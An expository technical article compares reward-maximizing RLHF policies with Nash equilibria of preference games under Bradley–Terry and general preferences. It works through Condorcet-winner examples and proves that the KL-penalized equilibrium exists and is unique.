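# When Nash policies from preference games coincide with reward-maximizing RLHF policies

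## The two training targets and the question of when they agree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model on people's judgments. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a developer fits a numerical reward to their choices, then trains the model to produce responses with a high reward. Nash learning from human feedback uses no reward and instead treats the comparisons as a game between two players. Each player supplies a response, and the one whose response a rater prefers wins. Training moves the model toward the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no opponent beats more than half the time.

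Both methods start from the same comparisons and produce a probability distribution over responses. Suppose a single reward explains the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which converts differences in reward into probabilities of preference. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the two methods then agree, because both choose the response with the highest reward. In practice, developers add such a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the two methods then usually give different distributions even though the reward is exactly right. With the penalty in place, they agree again if the game's payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability of winning.

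### Comparisons and the reward behind them

The theory needs only one prompt at a time and a finite list of possible responses to it. A policy π is a probability distribution over that list, and a language model gives one such distribution for each prompt. In the theory, π can be any distribution, which is an idealization because a real network cannot represent every distribution exactly.

The data are pairwise comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the starting model produces two responses to a prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. The label doesn't include a score or show how strong the preference was. With enough labels, one can estimate the preference probability P(y ≻ y'), the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y'. These probabilities satisfy P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) =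 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2.

A preference probability of 0.7 may mean that every rater is somewhat unsure, or that 70% of raters firmly prefer y. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward fitting treats real disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. The distinction does not matter for comparing the two methods, since both take only P as input. Averaging P over a policy gives a win rate. P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π, and P(π ≻ π') is the chance that a draw from π beats a draw from π'.

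The Bradley–Terry model goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Each response has a reward r(y), and

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Solving for the rewards shows that the log-odds of winning equal the reward gap:

log[P(y ≻ y') / (1 − P(y ≻ y'))] = r(y) − r(y').

In the model, preferences depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward changes no preference. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that fits the model perfectly. Each entry in the table is the probability that a rater prefers the row's response to the column's.

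| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0 |
| y2 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The odds of y2 against y1 are 9 to 1, and the odds of y3 against y1 are 2 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of y2 against y3 must then be 9 to 2, so y2 is preferred with probability 9/11. The model therefore restricts which preferences it can represent, because three responses have three pairwise preference probabilities but only two free reward gaps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well.

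Fitting the reward is a form of logistic regression. The developer chooses r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if the true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. The two trained policies are easiest to compare in that limit, where P and r are both known exactly, because any gap between them then comes from the objectives and not from estimation error.

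### The RLHF policy

Given the reward, RLHF seeks the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π, μ), where KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/μ(y)).

The sums run over all responses. The reference policy μ is the model from which training starts, and it gives every response a positive probability. The divergence KL(π, μ) is zero when π equals μ and positive otherwise, so the coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from μ. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The fitted reward is accurate only near the kind of response it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

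The maximizer has a closed form, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues include the derivation. Since r(y) = β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty merge into one sum:

J(π) = β·Σ π(y)·log[μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

Let Z be the total of μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let

π_β(y) = μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one, so π_β is a policy. Putting Z·π_β(y) in place of the numerator inside the logarithm gives

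J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π_β).

The term β·log Z does not depend on π. The divergence KL(π, π_β) is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β, so the unique maximizer is π_β, the RLHF policy.

Taking the ratio for two responses removes Z:

π_β(y)/π_β(y') = [μ(y)/μ(y')]·exp((r(y) − r(y'))/β).

Under Bradley–Terry, exp(r(y) − r(y')) is the odds that a rater prefers y to y'. RLHF therefore multiplies the relative probability of two responses under the reference policy by their preference odds raised to the power 1/β. In the example, with μ uniform and β = 1, the responses y1, y2 and y3 get probabilities 1/12, 9/12 and 2/12. Halving β squares the odds, and the probabilities become 1/86, 81/86 and 4/86. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to y2.

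Nobody computes π_β directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Developers approximate π_β with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.). Direct preference optimization doesn't train a separate reward model, but it has the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The preference game

In the preference game, one player picks a policy π and the other picks π'. Each policy produces a response, and a random rater chooses between the two responses. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π') and the second player's is P(π' ≻ π). The payoffs always sum to one, so the game is constant-sum, and swapping the policies swaps the payoffs, so it is also symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies at which neither player can gain by switching alone.

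An equilibrium always exists, and the reason is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The payoff P(π ≻ π') is an average over draws from both policies, so it is linear in π when π' stays fixed and linear in π' when π stays fixed. For payoffs of this kind the theorem says that a player loses nothing by committing first:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π').

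The common value, v, is one half by symmetry. Since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), the right-hand side equals one minus the second player's max-min payoff. The second player faces the same game as the first, so that payoff is also v, which gives v = 1 − v. A policy that attains the maximum on the left therefore wins at least half the time against every policy. If both players use it, each gets one half and neither can do better by switching, so it is a Nash policy. To verify that a policy is Nash, it is enough to check that no single response beats it more than half the time, because then no mixture of responses does either. The argument doesn't assume a reward function, and it holds even when preferences are cyclic.

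Nash policies were studied in voting theory long before language models. There, the raters are voters, the responses are candidates, and a Nash policy is called a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, credit the rule to Peter Fishburn in 1984 and trace an earlier version, which uses only who wins each majority contest and not by how much, to Germain Kreweras in 1965. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, arrived at the same object, which they named the von Neumann winner, through a machine learning problem where a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which one wins. They score a duel from −1 to +1, so the value of their game is zero, which corresponds to a win probability of one half. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues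 brought the equilibrium into reinforcement learning from human preferences in 2023. Munos and colleagues followed that year with a KL-penalized version for language models, and Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, studied how much data it takes to learn the penalized equilibrium.

The penalized game keeps the win probability and charges both players for distance from μ. Munos and colleagues write the first player's payoff as

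P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ).

The opponent's penalty enters with a plus sign so that the two players' payoffs still sum to one. It doesn't affect the first player's choice because it doesn't depend on π. Each player in effect maximizes their own win probability minus τ times their own divergence. The penalties are there for much the same reason as in RLHF, because a learned preference model is most accurate near the responses in its training data. For τ > 0 this game has exactly one equilibrium, and its policy is the regularized Nash policy.

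The RLHF objective and the penalized game use the same reference policy and the same kind of penalty, but they score responses differently. RLHF scores a response by its reward, which is a fixed number. The game uses the response's win rate, which depends on the opponent's policy and can't exceed one, however large the reward gap.

### Condorcet winners

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response with probability above one half. In the table it is y2, which beats y1 with probability 9/10 and y3 with probability 9/11. There can be at most one, since two would each have to beat the other with probability above one half.

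There may also be no response that beats every other. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, each with a consistent ranking. One ranks y3 over y1 over y2, another ranks y2 over y3 over y1, and the last ranks y1 over y2 over y3. Two of the three raters therefore prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. The Nash policy gives each response probability 1/3. Some mixing is unavoidable because each response loses to another. No Bradley–Terry reward can produce this cycle, since it would need r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1).

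A method is Condorcet consistent if it puts all the probability on the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A method that gives the winner 99% of the probability does not qualify. The game without a penalty meets this definition because, as Dudík and colleagues observe, a Condorcet winner is always the unique von Neumann winner.

### Letters for the penalty

Throughout, β is the penalty coefficient in RLHF, τ is the one in the game, and μ is the reference policy. Notation varies between papers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses τ in the RLHF objective, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses β in the game.

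| Work | Objective | Coefficient on the KL term | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | RLHF | β | π_ref |
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | RLHF | τ | π_ref |
| *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* | RLHF | τ | π_ref |
| Halpern and colleagues | RLHF | 1/β | π_base |
| Munos and colleagues | game | τ | μ |
| Ye and colleagues | game | 1/η | π_0 |
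| *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* | game | β | π_ref |

The symbols β and μ are easy to misread. A larger β means a weaker penalty in Halpern and colleagues' survey but a stronger one in most other papers. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper, μ is the policy that generated the compared responses, which may differ from the reference policy.

The coefficients also have different units, since β is measured in log-odds, like the rewards, which have no upper limit, while τ is measured in probability, which lies between zero and one. Setting τ equal to β therefore has no special meaning in the ordinary game, and a fair test of agreement has to allow any value of τ that might reproduce the RLHF policy for a given β.

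### Two views of what the game adds

On one view, the game adds nothing when a reward exists. Papers tend to imply this in how they motivate the game, and less often claim it outright. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, presents reward fitting as restrictive when preferences are heterogeneous, cyclic or otherwise a poor match for a single Bradley–Terry reward. A reader could easily conclude that RLHF is enough when the match is good. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) comes closer to arguing for this view. A general preference model scores each pair of responses, and if that score is the difference between the two responses' separate rewards, fitting the preference model is equivalent to fitting the Bradley–Terry reward in RLHF.

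That equivalence is correct but covers only the fitting step. Two developers with identical preference probabilities can still train toward different policies if one maximizes expected reward and the other looks for an equilibrium of win rates.

The view matters in practice because the game is harder to solve. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the game's drawback as the need for min-max optimization, whereas RLHF needs only ordinary minimization. If the game added nothing under the Bradley–Terry model, that extra work would be wasted wherever that model holds. Experiments have not settled the matter. In a text summarization test by Munos and colleagues, a large language model acting as judge preferred the best game-trained model to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution against reading much into such comparisons, since one model learned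 from a fitted preference model and the other from a fitted reward, and the quality of those fits affects the result.

Munos and colleagues also hold the opposing view, that under constraints or regularization, maximizing reward and maximizing the probability of winning are different objectives even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Their example is the three-response table above, where y2 is the best choice under both objectives if all policies are allowed. The objectives disagree only when policies must keep a fixed ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2. A KL penalty does not impose that kind of limit. They describe a two-step decision in which a heavy penalty would nearly do so, but they do not compute the equilibrium of the ordinary penalized game and compare it with π_β.

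## Without a penalty, a Bradley–Terry reward makes the two agree

When β and τ are zero, no penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy. RLHF then maximizes the expected reward Σ π(y)·r(y), and the payoff in the game is just the win probability. Under Bradley–Terry, the response with the highest reward is the best reply to every opponent, so the game adds nothing to reward maximization.

### The dominance argument

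Suppose first that one response, y*, has a higher reward than all the others. A policy's expected reward is an average of the responses' rewards, so it is highest only when all the probability is on y*. The RLHF policy therefore always chooses y*.

For the game, suppose that preferences follow

P(y ≻ z) = F(r(y) − r(z)),

where F is strictly increasing and F(0) = 1/2. Bradley–Terry is the case F = σ. Take any other response y, and any response z that the opponent might give. Since r(y*) − r(z) is larger than r(y) − r(z),

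P(y* ≻ z) = F(r(y*) − r(z)) > F(r(y) − r(z)) = P(y ≻ z).

The response y* strictly dominates y. The inequality holds for each z, so averaging over any opposing policy π' gives P(y* ≻ π') > P(y ≻ π'). A player who gives y any probability can therefore do better by moving that probability to y*. Neither player can improve by changing policy in equilibrium, so both play y* with certainty and the Nash policy is unique. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the Bradley–Terry case this way.

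In the previous section's three-response example from Munos and colleagues, y2 dominates the other responses. It wins with probability 9/10 against y1, 1/2 against itself and 9/11 against y3, each time more often than y1 or y3 would. It also has the highest reward, so both methods always choose it. The policy they agree on is extreme, because it never chooses y1 even though one rater in ten prefers y1 to y2.

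Dominance is a stronger property than equilibrium requires. A developer could therefore skip the min-max problem and maximize the win rate against any fixed opponent, such as the reference policy, and still get y*.

The proof works whenever a higher reward raises a response's chance of winning against each opponent. The win probability doesn't have to follow the logistic formula. For example, the same proof applies to Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons, where F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable (the probit link). The win probability doesn't even have to be a function of the difference between rewards.

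Developers usually fit the logistic model whether or not it is the right one. If the true link is probit, the fitted reward gaps will be wrong, but their order will still be right. This follows from a theorem by Halpern and colleagues, which assumes unlimited data, a separate reward for each response, and comparisons in which both responses are drawn from the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate over that distribution. A response with a higher true reward does better against every opponent, so its average is higher too. Without a penalty, the optimal policy depends only on which responses rank highest, so the wrong link function doesn't change it.

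### Ties for the highest reward

Several responses may share the highest reward, as two wordings of the same answer easily could. Let T be the set of these responses. The RLHF solutions are all the policies that put their whole probability on T, however they divide it among those responses.

The game has exactly the same solutions. Any response outside T does strictly worse than a member of T against every opponent, so no Nash policy uses it. Two members of T have equal rewards, so each beats the other with probability F(0) = 1/2. Every mixture over T therefore wins exactly half the time against another mixture over T and more than half the time against any other policy, so all these mixtures are Nash policies.

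The two problems have the same set of solutions, but two training runs could still end at different solutions. A very small KL penalty would determine the choice for RLHF, because the ratio formula for π_β implies that responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under μ.

Two responses with equal Bradley–Terry rewards win equally often against any third response, but two responses that split the raters evenly may not. Suppose that raters split evenly between y1 and y2, 90% prefer y1 to y3, and only 60% prefer y2 to y3. No Bradley–Terry reward fits these preferences, because the even split would require y1 and y2 to win equally often against y3. In the game, every mixture of y1 and y2 is a Nash policy, since y3 loses to both. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks y1 strictly first, so RLHF chooses only y1. That policy is one of the Nash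 policies, but the others do not maximize the fitted reward.

A tie can also mean that an individual rater has no preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) counts an indifferent rater as half a vote for each response and shows that the resulting game has the maximal lottery as its solution. Ordinary comparison data already has this form if indifferent raters choose at random, which is a reasonable assumption when the order of the two responses is also random. The half-vote rule keeps P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) equal to one, but the population can still split evenly, and then there can be more than one maximal lottery.

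### The game needs only a Condorcet winner

The unpenalized game is Condorcet consistent, as the previous section noted, and the proof requires no reward. Let y* be a Condorcet winner and let π be a policy that gives some probability to other responses. Then

P(y* ≻ π) = π(y*)·1/2 + Σ π(y)·P(y* ≻ y),

where the sum runs over the responses other than y*. Each P(y* ≻ y) in the sum exceeds 1/2, so the total does too. Some response beats π more than half the time, which means that π isn't a Nash policy. Only the policy that always plays y* is left, and it does qualify because nothing beats y* more than half the time.

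Liu and colleagues add a converse, assuming that no two different responses split the raters evenly. If a Nash policy always plays a single response, that response must win at least half the time against each of the others. Since there are no ties, it wins more than half the time and is therefore a Condorcet winner. So a Nash policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The mixture then contains at least three responses, because if there were only two, one would beat the other and so would beat the mixture.

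They defend the assumption by arguing that an odd number of raters with strict rankings can't split evenly, and that a more precise comparison can resolve an even split if one occurs. The assumption is required only for the converse, that there is a Condorcet winner whenever a Nash policy plays a single response. The converse fails for the even split between y1 and y2 above, where the game has Nash policies that play a single response although there is no Condorcet winner. The proof that a Condorcet winner is the unique solution requires only that none of the winner's own comparisons are tied.

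A Condorcet winner need not dominate. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Each entry in the table is the probability that raters prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | against y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

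The response y4 beats each of the others, so it is the unique Nash policy. But against an opponent who always plays y1, the best reply is y3, which beats y1 54% of the time, while y4 beats y1 53% of the time. A developer who optimized against that fixed opponent would therefore end up with y3 instead of the Nash policy, y4. Under Bradley–Terry, the best reply would be the same against any opponent.

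The sizes of the majorities don't affect the result. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P with a transformed payoff Ψ(P) and ask which transformations keep the game Condorcet consistent. Their condition is that Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) when t is above one half, and strictly less than Ψ(1/2) when t is below it. This suffices because the first player can guarantee a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) by playing the Condorcet winner, while any policy that sometimes plays something else gets less than that against an opponent who plays the Condorcet winner. A learned preference model can therefore be wrong about every margin and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided that it gets the direction of each majority right and assigns 1/2 to a response compared with itself.

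### How much of Bradley–Terry the agreement needs

RLHF has no such guarantee, because its result depends on the reward it maximizes. Assume that there are no ties, and let r be that reward. There are three properties it might have, from the most demanding to the least:

- **Exact fit:** r reproduces every preference probability through the Bradley–Terry formula.
- **Correct order:** r(y) > r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y'.
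- **Correct top:** there is a Condorcet winner, and r is highest there.

If a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly, one response beats another with probability σ(t), where t is the first response's reward minus the second's. Since σ(t) exceeds 1/2 only when t is positive, the reward ranks the responses in the order of majority preference. The response with the highest reward therefore beats every other, which makes it the Condorcet winner. This is enough for the two policies to agree, even if the reward misorders the other responses, because without a penalty the RLHF policy always produces the highest-reward response and the Nash policy always produces the Condorcet winner.

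When r has a single highest response, RLHF plays it with probability 1, so the methods agree only if the Nash policy does too. Liu and colleagues prove that this requires the response to be a Condorcet winner, so a correct top is also necessary for agreement.

Neither of the weaker properties requires the stronger ones. If 60% of raters prefer y1 to y2, 60% prefer y2 to y3, and 60% prefer y1 to y3, no reward fits exactly, because under Bradley–Terry the last figure would have to be about 69%. A reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons still ranks the three responses correctly. In the four-response table, majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, so no reward can agree with all of them. But y4 has the highest average win rate against the other responses, 0.52, and therefore the highest fitted reward, and both methods choose it.

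Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, some reward agrees with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Even without a cycle, RLHF and the game may disagree, because the fitting procedure need not find that reward. Liu and colleagues and Maura-Rivero and colleagues both use an example in which two of five raters rank y1 over y2 over y3, and the other three rank y3 over y1 over y2. The table gives the fitted reward when each pair is compared equally often, with y2's reward set to zero.

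| | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | average against the others | fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| y2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| y3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.24 |

The Condorcet winner is y3, and a reward that ranked the responses y3, y1, y2 would match every majority. But all five raters prefer y1 to y2, which raises y1's average win rate enough that the fitted reward ranks y1 first. The RLHF policy therefore chooses y1 instead of y3, the Nash policy's choice.

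Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, with three colours as the possible responses and no KL penalty for either method. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates the game. The RLHF copy put nearly all its probability on the colour in the role of y1, while the self-play copy put nearly all its probability on the Condorcet winner. When they removed the colour in the role of y2, both copies chose the majority's favourite. This is expected, because two responses have only one preference probability between them, and any value strictly between zero and one fits Bradley–Terry. The setting is artificial, and the experiment doesn't measure how often real preference data behave like this.

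The failure can occur even when no comparison is unanimous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A beats both B and C with log-odds ε, and B beats C with log-odds 5ε. For small ε, the fitted rewards are approximately 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and zero for C, so the Condorcet winner A comes second however close the preferences are to an even split. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that fitted rewards can violate the majority order even when every pair is compared equally often.

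Discarding the margins before fitting does help. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's verdict, so a 60% preference becomes 100%. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A Condorcet winner wins all of its contests and every other response loses at least one, so the Condorcet winner ranks first and the two methods agree. In the five-rater example, y3 now wins two contests and y1 wins one. Because y3 wins every recorded comparison, its fitted reward has no finite optimum, but training still raises it above the others.

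Using a single label per pair also removes the margins, but the results are less reliable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF is Condorcet consistent when a single evaluator labels each comparison. If consistency here refers to the recorded labels, the labels may still misrepresent the population. Suppose one of the five raters, drawn at random and independently for each pair, gives the label. Then y3 wins both its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, y1 wins both of its contests with probability 0.4, and otherwise the labels form a cycle. RLHF would therefore favour y1 more often than y3, the response that most raters prefer.

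## Existence and uniqueness of the penalized equilibrium

With a KL penalty, the preference game has exactly one Nash policy, the regularized Nash policy π_τ, for every coefficient τ > 0. Without the penalty, it has many whenever several responses tie for the top. Because π_τ is unique, the comparison with the RLHF policy π_β is between two specific policies.

### The equilibrium equation

Suppose the opponent always plays the policy π'. The first player then chooses π to maximize

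Σ π(y)·P(y ≻ π') − τ·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/μ(y)),

since the opponent's own penalty drops out. This is the RLHF objective with the win rate against π' as the reward and τ in place of β, so the formula for π_β gives the unique best reply:

π(y) = μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z.

At this policy, every response y has the same marginal payoff, P(y ≻ π') − τ·log(π(y)/μ(y)) up to a constant, so moving a little probability from one response to another can't increase the policy's payoff.

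When both players use the same policy in equilibrium, that policy is the best reply to itself:

π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ).

Conversely, any policy that satisfies this equation is an equilibrium policy. Because π_τ appears on both sides, we can't evaluate the equation directly the way we can evaluate the formula for π_β once the reward is known.

With two responses the equation does have an explicit solution. If raters prefer y1 to y2 with probability p, then y1's win rate exceeds y2's by p − 1/2 against every opponent, so

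π_τ(y1)/π_τ(y2) = [μ(y1)/μ(y2)]·exp((p − 1/2)/τ).

For p = 0.7, τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ, the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, and y1 gets about 88% of the probability. With three or more responses, the gap between two responses' win rates usually depends on the opponent, and the equilibrium has no general closed form.

Win rates lie between zero and one, which limits how far the equilibrium can move from μ. Vojnović (2026) derives the bound π_τ(y) ≥ μ(y)·e^(−1/τ) in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*. Every response therefore keeps some probability, even one that loses to all the others.

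### Why an equilibrium exists

Munos and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists using Maurice Sion's 1958 minimax theorem, which extends von Neumann's from payoffs that are linear in each player's policy to payoffs that are concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's. The penalized payoff P_τ(π ≻ π') meets this condition because the win probability is linear in each policy and KL(π, μ) is convex in π. The payoff subtracts the first player's penalty, which makes it concave in π, and adds the opponent's, which makes it convex in π'. Policies over a finite list form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the payoff is continuous on it. Sion's theorem then implies that the first player loses nothing by committing to a policy before the opponent does.

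To find the value of the game, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use the fact that any policy gets exactly 1/2 against a copy of itself, since the two penalties cancel:

1/2 = max over π of P_τ(π ≻ π)
≥ max over π of min over π' of P_τ(π ≻ π')
= min over π' of max over π of P_τ(π ≻ π')
≥ min over π' of P_τ(π' ≻ π') = 1/2.

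The first inequality holds because the worst opponent is at least as bad for a player as a copy of the player's own policy. The last inequality holds because the best reply to π' does at least as well as a copy of π'. The chain begins and ends at 1/2, so the value is 1/2. As in the unpenalized game, a policy that attains the max-min value is then an equilibrium policy.

Two other existence proofs don't require the payoffs to have a constant sum. J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that an equilibrium exists in any game where the strategy sets are convex and compact, the payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy. Munos and colleagues also cite this theorem. Vojnović applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to the map that takes each policy to its best reply. The map is continuous and sends the set of policies into itself, so some policy is its own best reply.

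### Why there is only one

The uniqueness proof of Munos and colleagues compares two supposed equilibria. In one, the players use p and p'. In the other, they use q and q'. At the equilibrium (p, p'), the first player can't gain by shifting slightly from p toward q. The first-order gain from that shift is the change in each probability times the marginal payoff, so

Σ [q(y) − p(y)]·[P(y ≻ p') − τ·log(p(y)/μ(y))] ≤ 0.

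At (q, q'), the first player can't gain by shifting from q toward p either:

Σ [p(y) − q(y)]·[P(y ≻ q') − τ·log(q(y)/μ(y))] ≤ 0.

The second player's payoffs give two more inequalities of the same kind, with primed and unprimed policies exchanged. The proof adds all four.

In the sum, each win probability appears next to the same contest seen from the other side. The preference terms are

[P(q ≻ p') + P(p' ≻ q)] + [P(p ≻ q') + P(q' ≻ p)] − [P(p ≻ p') + P(p' ≻ p)] − [P(q ≻ q') + P(q' ≻ q)].

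Each bracket equals one, because one of the two responses must win, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. In the penalty terms μ cancels, and the first player's part becomes τ·Σ [p(y) − q(y)]·log(p(y)/q(y)), which is τ·[KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)]. The second player's part has the same form, and the four inequalities together say that

τ·[KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) + KL(p', q') + KL(q', p')] ≤ 0.

With τ > 0, all four divergences must be zero, so p = q and p' = q', and the equilibrium is unique. Both players use the same policy in it, since otherwise swapping their policies would give a second equilibrium.

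Munos and colleagues present the calculation as a test from Rosen's paper. The test multiplies the difference between the players' marginal payoffs at two pairs of policies by the difference between the pairs, and the product must be negative. Here it equals minus τ times the sum of the four divergences. Vojnović gives a shorter argument for a single policy. If p and q both satisfy the equilibrium equation, one can take logarithms, subtract, and weight the difference by p(y) − q(y). This leaves the divergences on one side and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0 on the other.

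The preference terms cancel for any preferences, including cyclic and Bradley–Terry ones, so the penalty alone makes the equilibrium unique. When τ = 0, the final inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true of any two equilibria. The unpenalized game can therefore have many equilibria, such as all the mixtures of two tied responses.

### What the proofs assume

The list of responses can be infinite, although the proof is easier when it is finite. By the equilibrium equation, any best reply gives each response between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its probability under μ. On an infinite list, such as all texts of any length, these bounds keep the divergences in the uniqueness proof finite. They also confine the best replies to a compact set, so Schauder's version of Brouwer's theorem still gives existence. Without the penalty, no Nash policy exists if a Bradley–Terry reward rises without limit along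 an infinite list, because every response then loses to a later one more than half the time.

If μ gives some response probability zero, any policy that uses the response incurs an infinite penalty, so neither player uses it and the game reduces to the responses that μ can produce. This smaller game has a unique equilibrium, but the omitted response might have been the Condorcet winner, and its probability stays zero however small τ is. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every text some probability, so in practice the problem is responses whose probability is tiny rather than zero.

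The set of allowed policies must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Linear constraints preserve this property. In the example from Munos and colleagues where y1 must have twice the probability of y2, the penalized game still has a unique equilibrium, although the equilibrium equation no longer describes it. Without convexity, there may be no equilibrium. For example, in the three-rater cycle, each response loses to another with probability 2/3. If μ is uniform and players can choose only single responses, every choice has the same penalty, log 3, and the opponent can always switch to a response that beats it.

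A neural network's policies don't form a convex set in general, because the average of two of them may not match any setting of the weights. Training also adjusts the weights rather than the probabilities themselves. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this makes the objective non-convex, so convergence to the equilibrium isn't guaranteed without further assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the policy changes smoothly with the weights and that the gradient is small only near an equilibrium. These conditions hold when every response has its own adjustable score. Under these assumptions, simple self-play converges if τ is large enough relative to constants that describe the network. A version that also penalizes distance from a recent copy of the policy converges without that condition on τ. For a real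 language model, the uniqueness theorem therefore describes the target of training but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

The last assumption is that P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. Raters or AI judges who favour whichever response they see first can violate it. Suppose a judge always sees the first player's response first. The judge picks a 90% of the time when shown a and then b, but picks each response half the time when shown b and then a, or two copies of the same response. If the second player wins whenever the first does not, the payoffs still have a constant sum, so the cancellation still works and the equilibrium is still unique. But the players no longer use the same policy. With μ uniform and τ = 0.2, the first player chooses a about 61% of the time and the second about 77%, so there is no single regularized Nash policy to compare with π_β. Averaging the judge's verdicts over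 both orders solves this. The preference for a over b becomes 0.7, and both players then choose a about 73% of the time.

### The limit of a small penalty

When the unpenalized game has several Nash policies, lowering τ toward zero selects one of them. Let π° be any Nash policy of the unpenalized game. Since π_τ is the equilibrium policy of the penalized game, it gets at least 1/2 against π°:

P(π_τ ≻ π°) − τ·KL(π_τ, μ) + τ·KL(π°, μ) ≥ 1/2.

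No policy beats π° more than half the time, so P(π_τ ≻ π°) is at most 1/2. The penalty terms must make up the difference, and therefore

KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(π°, μ).

At every τ, the penalized equilibrium is at least as close to μ as any unpenalized Nash policy.

As τ goes to zero, the penalties vanish, so any limit of π_τ wins at least half the time against every opponent and is a Nash policy of the unpenalized game. By the inequality, this limit is also at least as close to μ as every other Nash policy. Only one Nash policy can be closest to μ, because the Nash policies form a convex set and KL(π, μ) is strictly convex in π. Therefore π_τ converges to that policy.

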